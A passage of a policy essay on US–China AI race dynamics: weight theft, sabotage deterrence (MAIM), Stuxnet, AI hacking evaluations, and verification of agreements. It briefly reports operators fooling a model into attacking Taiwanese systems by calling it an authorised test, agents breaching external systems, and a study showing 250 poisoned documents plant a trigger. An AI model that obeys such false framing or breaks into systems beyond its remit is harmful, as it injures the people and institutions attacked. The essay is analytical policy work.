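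In the first row, a spy who learned only that two bitter rivals were close would help raise the average risk from 33 to 42 percent. If the spying also halved every lead, the average would rise to 67 percent, so in this case losing the lead adds more danger than the knowledge does.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, so the team with the higher score no longer wins for certain. Its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718, d is its advantage in score and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With an advantage of 0.2, it wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 73 percent if m is 5 and 98 percent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the leader's safety is again the lead divided by the enmity, as in the earlier model.

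Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because cutting corners is pointless if it hardly improves the chance of winning. The effect of openness also depends on decisiveness. In a simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above 6. Below that, openness mainly shows weak teams that they are too far behind to bother racing. This fits Albert Einstein's statement after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Spies might therefore calm a race by reporting a rival's weakness, though they speed it up when they steal the rival's secrets. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention an estimate that spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year or two, but leave modelling espionage to future work.

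### Where the models may be wrong

In both models, the race ends with one winner. AI companies have so far released one AI model after another, and a lead of a few months has not decided the race. Its decisiveness therefore looks low, which means theft adds less danger. Decisiveness could rise quickly if AI began to automate AI research and a small lead grew into a large one. Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness rose in the race for the atomic bomb as scientists became more certain that the bomb would work.

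In the basic models, risk also depends only on the winner's safety, but a state that steals a model and runs it without safeguards can cause harm even while behind. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions matter too, total risk rises, partly because each side bears a smaller share of the consequences of its own carelessness. But a thief might also take safety techniques, and if these made precautions easier for the laggard, the theft could do some good.

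A more serious problem for the argument about theft is that the leader's closest rival may be from its own country. For races with more than two teams, Armstrong and colleagues define the lead as the distance to the second-best team. Between 5 February and 5 March 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each released a model that scored between 155 and 157 on Epoch AI's index. If a Chinese company moved from fourth place to a close third, the lead by this definition would stay the same.

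Theft can still matter in a crowded race if enmity is higher between countries than between American companies, as it may be. Suppose a leader is 0.1 ahead of a domestic rival, with an enmity of 0.2, and 0.6 ahead of a foreign rival, with an enmity of 1. The domestic rival limits the leader's safety to 0.5 and the foreign one limits it to 0.6, so the leader chooses 0.5. If a theft cuts the lead over the foreign rival to 0.2, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. This example goes beyond the published model, which gives every pair of teams the same enmity. It also suggests that perfect security against China would still leave a 50 percent chance of disaster under these assumptions.

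Other researchers disagree about whether a large lead is safe. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Theft would then be dangerous because it helps the laggard catch up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise this line of work as finding that a larger gap increases the risk when enmity is high. A theft that narrowed the gap between bitter enemies could therefore make both safer.

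There is little evidence about how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves earned more money but increased the risk of a setback at the end. Players tended to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had, and those who were behind chose it more than those who were ahead. But the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and the researchers looked for it only after their preregistered hypotheses failed. Players also risked only their own winnings, not a disaster for everyone, so the experiment is weak support for the idea that falling behind makes a race less safe.

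### Does a secure lead buy time for caution?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of a year or two would leave enough time to get safety right, while a lead of a month or two might not. Any theft that shortens the lead therefore leaves less time for safety work.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) offers a way to estimate how long a cautious leader would need to pause. In its model, two firms develop AI while safety research advances at a steady but slower pace, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm has gone beyond what is safe. If safety research moves at half the top speed of development, a leader that has gone six months too far has to pause for a year to let safety research catch up. A rival seven months behind, working at full speed, would draw level after seven months, so the lead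 covers a little over half of the pause. If a theft cut the lead to two months, the lead would cover only a sixth of the pause.

This is useful only if the leader actually pauses, and there is some reason to doubt that it would, because the United States kept going in two earlier races after learning it could slow down without losing. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the United States built up its missiles in the late 1950s because it believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union four, yet by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Their paper also cites Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany had clearly lost the war.

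AI developers have at least said that they would behave differently. Anthropic has promised to delay a dangerous model if no competitor will soon match it. This makes caution depend on having a lead, which supports the case for protecting one. But three American companies are so close together that the condition will rarely be met, regardless of what China steals.

A second objection is that rivals who are roughly level may restrain each other. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote him in *Racing to Ruin* and examine when such a pause could hold without enforcement. If the danger is high enough, each firm prefers to stop if the other does. When each can see at once that the other has stopped, neither goes far beyond the point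 where the risk outweighs the profit. If each learns of the other's stop too slowly, or the firms think their rival may never stop, both may race until disaster is certain.

Parity plays a more direct role in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In its cautious equilibrium, the firm that is behind always develops at full speed, and the two firms pause together only once they are level. A theft would make them level sooner without making the most advanced model any more dangerous. But both firms keep racing if they consider the danger low, and they give up on pausing if they have already gone too far beyond what is safe. Hidden progress also makes restraint harder, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

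Fudenberg and Koh wrote about profit-seeking firms and only suggest that their results might apply to the United States and China. States may care more than firms do about relative power and disagree more about how large the danger is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) nevertheless argues that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. It assumes that a government either pauses completely or races with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Real governments have many options in between, and they do not agree on a figure like 15 percent.

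The case for protecting a lead seems stronger while the two sides disagree about the danger, because a trailing state that sees little risk will use stolen secrets to go faster. If both came to see the danger as high, a lead would matter less than being able to check whether the other side had stopped. A spy can sometimes provide that information without stealing any model weights, but a government that catches a spy inside its best developer's network will probably assume the goal was theft.

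## Would states turn from theft to sabotage, and can they agree on limits?

Several states have the skill to sabotage AI projects, and a state that expected a rival to gain a permanent advantage would have a motive. There is no public evidence that any state has sabotaged a frontier AI developer. The closest precedent is Stuxnet, malicious code that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, and estimates of the delay it caused range from almost nothing to two years. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to discuss AI and warn each other of serious incidents, but they have not agreed to limit what they build. Limits on the use of advanced models would be hard to check if either side could secretly copy the weights.

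### The argument for deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers what states would do if a rival came close to superintelligence. A state with sole control of such AI might develop weapons that overcame even nuclear deterrence, and its rivals could not rely on a promise never to use them. They would therefore try to disable the project first, and the prospect of sabotage would discourage all states from seeking sole control of superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

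They describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions. The last column of the table adds what the victim would probably notice.

| Step | Example | What the victim notices |
|---|---|---|
| Spying | Reading a developer's internal messages | Perhaps nothing |
| Covert sabotage | An insider alters training data, or hackers quietly spoil a training run | A model that performs worse than expected |
| Open cyberattack | Hackers disable a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant | The damage, but perhaps not who did it |
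| Physical attack | Missiles hit a data centre | The damage and probably the attacker |

States have sabotaged weapons programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubt that the threat would deter anyone, because a state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses the project anyway. Suppose success is worth W to the racing state, sabotage stops it with probability p, and being sabotaged costs it C more than stopping voluntarily would. The threat then deters only if

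p × C > (1 − p) × W

If sabotage works 80 percent of the time, C has to be more than a quarter of W. If the state would lose only the project, C is close to zero, and even a 95 percent chance of sabotage would not deter the state.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat is useful even against a determined rival. It could push the rival towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection. If the rival ignored milder attacks and fortified its project, others would learn how aggressive it was and could justify harsher steps. These effects raise C. But Hendrycks and Khoja also expect that the winner could dominate everyone else, which makes W enormous and deterrence harder.

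### Whether rivals can see the danger in time

A state that threatens sabotage has to decide what would trigger it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and design their own successors. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that a developer can approach this point gradually, so no single step looks equivalent to a missile launch. This could become a practical problem as early as 2027, when Anthropic thinks its AI may be able to automate research.

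Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat need not be precise to deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. However, rivals may have left the grid alone for other reasons, such as having nothing to gain from an attack in peacetime.

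A rival's progress is also hard to see, and counting its data centres is not enough. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because it relied on better algorithms and needed fewer chips than they expected. Research is spread over many companies and sites, and a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it.

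False alarms are a serious problem when the real event is rare. Suppose a rival is close to superintelligence in one of every 20 periods that an intelligence service examines. The service recognises 90 percent of the real cases but also raises an alarm in 10 percent of the others. Only 32 percent of its alarms would be correct (0.045 / 0.14). A state that attacked after every alarm would hit a project that was not close to superintelligence about two times in three.

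Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They recommend inspections and regular talks to reduce it. They also dispute a claim by another critic, David Abecassis, that recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. They write that most projections put it at months to years, which would leave time to act. Nobody has seen such a process, so these projections are weak support for a plan that depends on having enough time.

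### What Stuxnet delayed, and for how long

Stuxnet is the best-documented case of cyber sabotage against an advanced technology programme. Researchers and journalists widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it. It targeted the Natanz plant, where Iran enriched uranium in fast-spinning centrifuges. The control computers had no internet connection, so the code probably arrived on memory sticks that contractors carried in.

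Once inside, Stuxnet checked for the Siemens controllers and motor settings used at Natanz. It made the centrifuges spin too fast for 15 minutes, waited about 27 days and then slowed them almost to a stop for 50 minutes. Meanwhile it sent normal readings to the operators, who could easily blame the resulting failures on faulty parts. A Belarusian security company discovered the code in June 2010.

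David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Iran replaced them within months, and its monthly output of low-enriched uranium rose during 2010. David Sanger of the New York Times reported in 2012 that officials in the Obama administration put the delay at 18 months to two years, though some experts were sceptical. In the *RUSI Journal* in 2013, Ivanka Barzashka called the evidence of damage circumstantial and argued that the attack might even have helped Iran. The officials' estimate depends on how far Iran would have got without Stuxnet, which nobody can observe, and the officials had reason to defend the operation. The rise in output makes a long delay from Stuxnet alone hard to believe, although faulty machines could have kept Iran from expanding even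 faster.

A much shorter delay could matter in AI. If one country's developers lead by seven months, a fault that delayed them by three would remove over 40 percent of the lead. But Stuxnet's makers needed years of preparation and detailed knowledge of machines that changed slowly. A frontier developer changes its code and chips much more often, so an attack built for last year's system might not work. Developers also save copies of a model during training. If they found a fault ten days after it began, they could return to an earlier copy and lose about ten days. Sabotage therefore delays them most when they don't notice it for a long time.

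Covert sabotage is a poor way to send a warning, because a developer that blames its own engineers for a failed training run has no reason to think a rival wants it to stop. Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that open attacks would stop a project for long, because the owner could rebuild a data centre or move the work elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easier to disrupt. They point to lax security, data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground, and chip supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years.

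### Whether the response would stay limited

Iran's response to Stuxnet partly supports the idea that cyber sabotage need not lead to war. Iran did not bomb anyone over it. American officials blamed Iran for an attack that wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, and American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over a campaign that flooded bank websites with traffic. But the sabotage did not settle the dispute, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Natanz and other Iranian nuclear sites.

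Iran is a poor guide to a contest between the United States and China because it had no nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation, and then their threat of sabotage would not be credible. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states will come to see a bid for superintelligence as a grave threat and accept attempts to disrupt it. That could happen, but a government whose data centre was under attack would probably not see its own project as a bid for dominance.

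Better security could make the AI race more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, states would have to rely on threats of missile strikes to deter each other, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend placing data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer civilians, but this might also make leaders more willing to order one.

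Some RAND researchers prefer to reduce the reasons for attacking. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience. A state that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to strike first. This works only if the breakthrough is survivable, which Hendrycks and colleagues doubt. Lonergan's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) cites the Hendrycks paper as an example of hype about AI and deterrence.

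### Why spying looks like preparation for sabotage

An intruder who can copy a model's weights can often alter or delete them too. The victim may not be able to tell from the break-in alone which the intruder intended, and the intruder's government may not have decided. Ben Buchanan described this problem in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017). States break into each other's networks early because access takes a long time to obtain, and sometimes they only want to learn what the other side is planning. A state that finds an intruder in its network still has to allow for an attack.

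American agencies had to judge whether Volt Typhoon, a group they linked to the Chinese state, was spying or preparing for sabotage. In February 2024 they said it had broken into communications, energy, transport and water networks, in some cases at least five years earlier. China denied responsibility. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services, partly because the networks held little that a spy would normally want. The same reasoning would not work at an AI developer, because a spy would also want access to the systems that a saboteur would attack.

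Technical defences against theft don't remove the danger of sabotage. A limit on outgoing data slows the theft of weights, but it doesn't block an instruction to corrupt a training run, which travels inwards and may be only a few thousand bytes long. In October 2025 Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could make models of very different sizes produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This fault is narrow and would not stop a rival's project, but the finding shows that some kinds of tampering require very little material.

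The result is the security dilemma that Jervis described. If China broke into an American developer just to learn how advanced its models were, the United States might respond by preparing access to Chinese data centres. China would then have reason to suspect sabotage. Arnold describes how each side could eventually decide to attack first because it expects the other to.

Uncertainty about who carried out an attack adds to the danger. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because a state may give up a project if it expects somebody to sabotage it. This is reasonable for the original threat, but they also want states to signal their discomfort through increasingly severe attacks, and a signal works only if the target knows who sent it. A third state could sabotage an American project and leave evidence pointing to China.

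### How better models help attackers and raise the stakes

AI adds to this problem because a model that is better at hacking gives its user more ways into a rival's network and is also more valuable to steal or disable. A thief could use the stolen model to break into the next developer's network.

AISI has measured how much AI models have improved at taking over a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps. With 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, while Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 in April and became the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in three of ten attempts.

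Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent (95 percent confidence interval). At 30 percent, an attacker would need just over three attempts per success on average, though probably more against active defenders. Models tested by March 2026 did much worse at a simulated attack on industrial controls, completing on average fewer than two of seven steps. That test was closer to sabotaging a real power plant or cooling system, but models have improved rapidly on the other test, so the low score is a poor reason for defenders to relax.

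Reports of real attacks suggest the same. Lee describes a July 2026 operation in which up to eight AI agents attacked Taiwanese government systems for four days. They mapped 21 systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took over 2,500 personnel records before turning to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Like GTG-1002, the operators told the model that the attack was an authorised security test. The details come from Dream, an Israeli security vendor, but Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that AI agents had broken into government systems. The ministry did not name the source of the attack or report any disruption. The move towards energy companies could have been spying, preparation for sabotage or an automated search for more targets.

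Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses in their own systems, and AI developers usually have the models first. But a system stays vulnerable until the fix is installed. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw behind EternalBlue 59 days before WannaCry spread, and many organisations had still not installed it. If an AI system can study a new patch and build an attack in a day, an organisation that takes 30 days to install the patch is exposed to that attack for 29 days. Defenders therefore need faster updates, networks that limit what an intruder can reach, and monitoring that keeps up with automated attacks.

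### What happened after the 2015 pledge

The United States and China have agreed to restrict cyber theft before. On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping said neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. The pledge did not cover spying for national security.

The American security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that the intrusions it detected and attributed to groups based in China had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge cannot have been the only cause. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. The sharpest fall came in the summer of 2015, when American officials were preparing sanctions. Xi was also reorganising the military and fighting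 corruption, which may have reduced unauthorised hacking for profit.

Some of the apparent decline may have come from better concealment. FireEye thought the remaining operations were more focused and sophisticated. If it had detected half of all intrusions before and a quarter afterwards, a 90 percent fall in detected intrusions would mean an 80 percent fall in actual ones. FireEye also saw only part of the market and sold protection against these attacks. Its competitor CrowdStrike reported attempts to break into American technology and drug companies that began the day after the pledge.

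The restraint did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior National Security Agency official, said China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. The next month the United States charged two Chinese men with hacking technology companies in association with the Ministry of State Security, and accused China of breaking its promise. China denied commercial cyber theft. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so Beijing had less to gain from preserving good relations.

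The episode suggests that a pledge can help when a government also expects consequences for breaking it, but it is a weak precedent for AI. China could claim that it wanted a frontier model to assess a military threat, even if a Chinese company later used the model. A pledge not to steal weights for any purpose would close this gap, but it would also forbid spying that both governments probably consider essential.

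### The dialogue and incident channel of 2026

Earlier talks on AI achieved little. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Chinese officials at a 2024 meeting in Switzerland dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and changed the subject to export controls. That November, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration initially showed little interest in continuing the talks, but Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments and revived the idea of an emergency channel.

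After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The two governments also agreed to set up an incident-reporting channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that China's says "AI" instead of "super intelligence".

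On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan does not commit either side to slowing AI development. A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

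Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a more general account from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi wanted the countries to prevent security risks together and keep AI under human control. The quoted account does not mention a specific military commitment. At the regional summit that day, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech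 disputes linger* reports that the leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

The incident channel could be useful even without limits on development. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that an AI agent breaking into systems in the other country would be a likely reason for a warning. This has become a realistic danger, as VOA cites a break-in at Hugging Face by almost 700 agents built with OpenAI's models and Australia's statement that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If something similar happened in China, an early warning could keep Beijing from treating an accident as an American attack.

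Making that call believable is harder, because a government that had ordered the attack could also blame a runaway agent. Logs might prove the attack was an accident, but they could also reveal how the model works or how its developer detects intrusions. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well both sides protect such information. Each country would also need to require its companies to report serious incidents, so that its government knows about them and can warn the other.

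Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the two countries can achieve for now. China is near enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept a limit.

### Why limits may need weights that cannot leave

If the two governments agreed to a limit, each would want to check that the other was keeping it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest starting with the chips. Inspectors could count them and install cameras, or new chips could report their own location. Data centres would then keep records of what the chips did. Inspectors could repeat some of the recorded work on machines that both sides trusted, and check that the chips had too little unexplained time for a large training run.

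This could work for limits on training even if the chip count were slightly wrong. Suppose a country has a million H100 chips and inspectors lose track of 0.1 percent of them. The 1,000 missing chips would need about 28 years to do as much computation as Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's training took. But if 16 chips can run a one-terabyte model for 200 people at once, the 1,000 chips could run 62 copies for more than 12,000 people at once. A small hidden site could therefore break a limit on using a model long before it could train one.

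Limits on use therefore depend on knowing where the weights are. Scher and Thiergart propose using strong security to keep weights inside a data centre and monitoring the data centre closely. This would also stop a third state from stealing a model whose owner had agreed not to use it. However, the agreement would need stronger protection than ordinary security, which is meant to keep thieves out. A rival government would want proof that the developer's own government could not secretly copy the weights, even though that government may control the building, the staff and the passwords.

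Some tools could serve both purposes. Hardware could let a group of 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but send very little outside the group. The chips could still produce text for users, but they couldn't efficiently join other groups in a large training run, and moving weights out would take much longer. Confidential computing could let a chip prove which approved program it is running without revealing the model. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough to resist a state, and that most of their proposed methods need years of development.

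Inspections create another risk of theft, because an inspector may learn the layout and weaknesses of a building designed to keep foreign governments out. Governments have more reason to allow inspections if entering the building does not give inspectors access to the weights.

Sabotage might also be used to enforce an agreement. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that violated it. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly think that wary states will not accept a halt unless they can detect and stop violations. Sabotage would remain possible even if weights were well protected from theft, because a data centre's power supply and cooling could still be exposed to attack. But a government that had agreed to leave them exposed would have to trust its rival not to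 attack on a false alarm.
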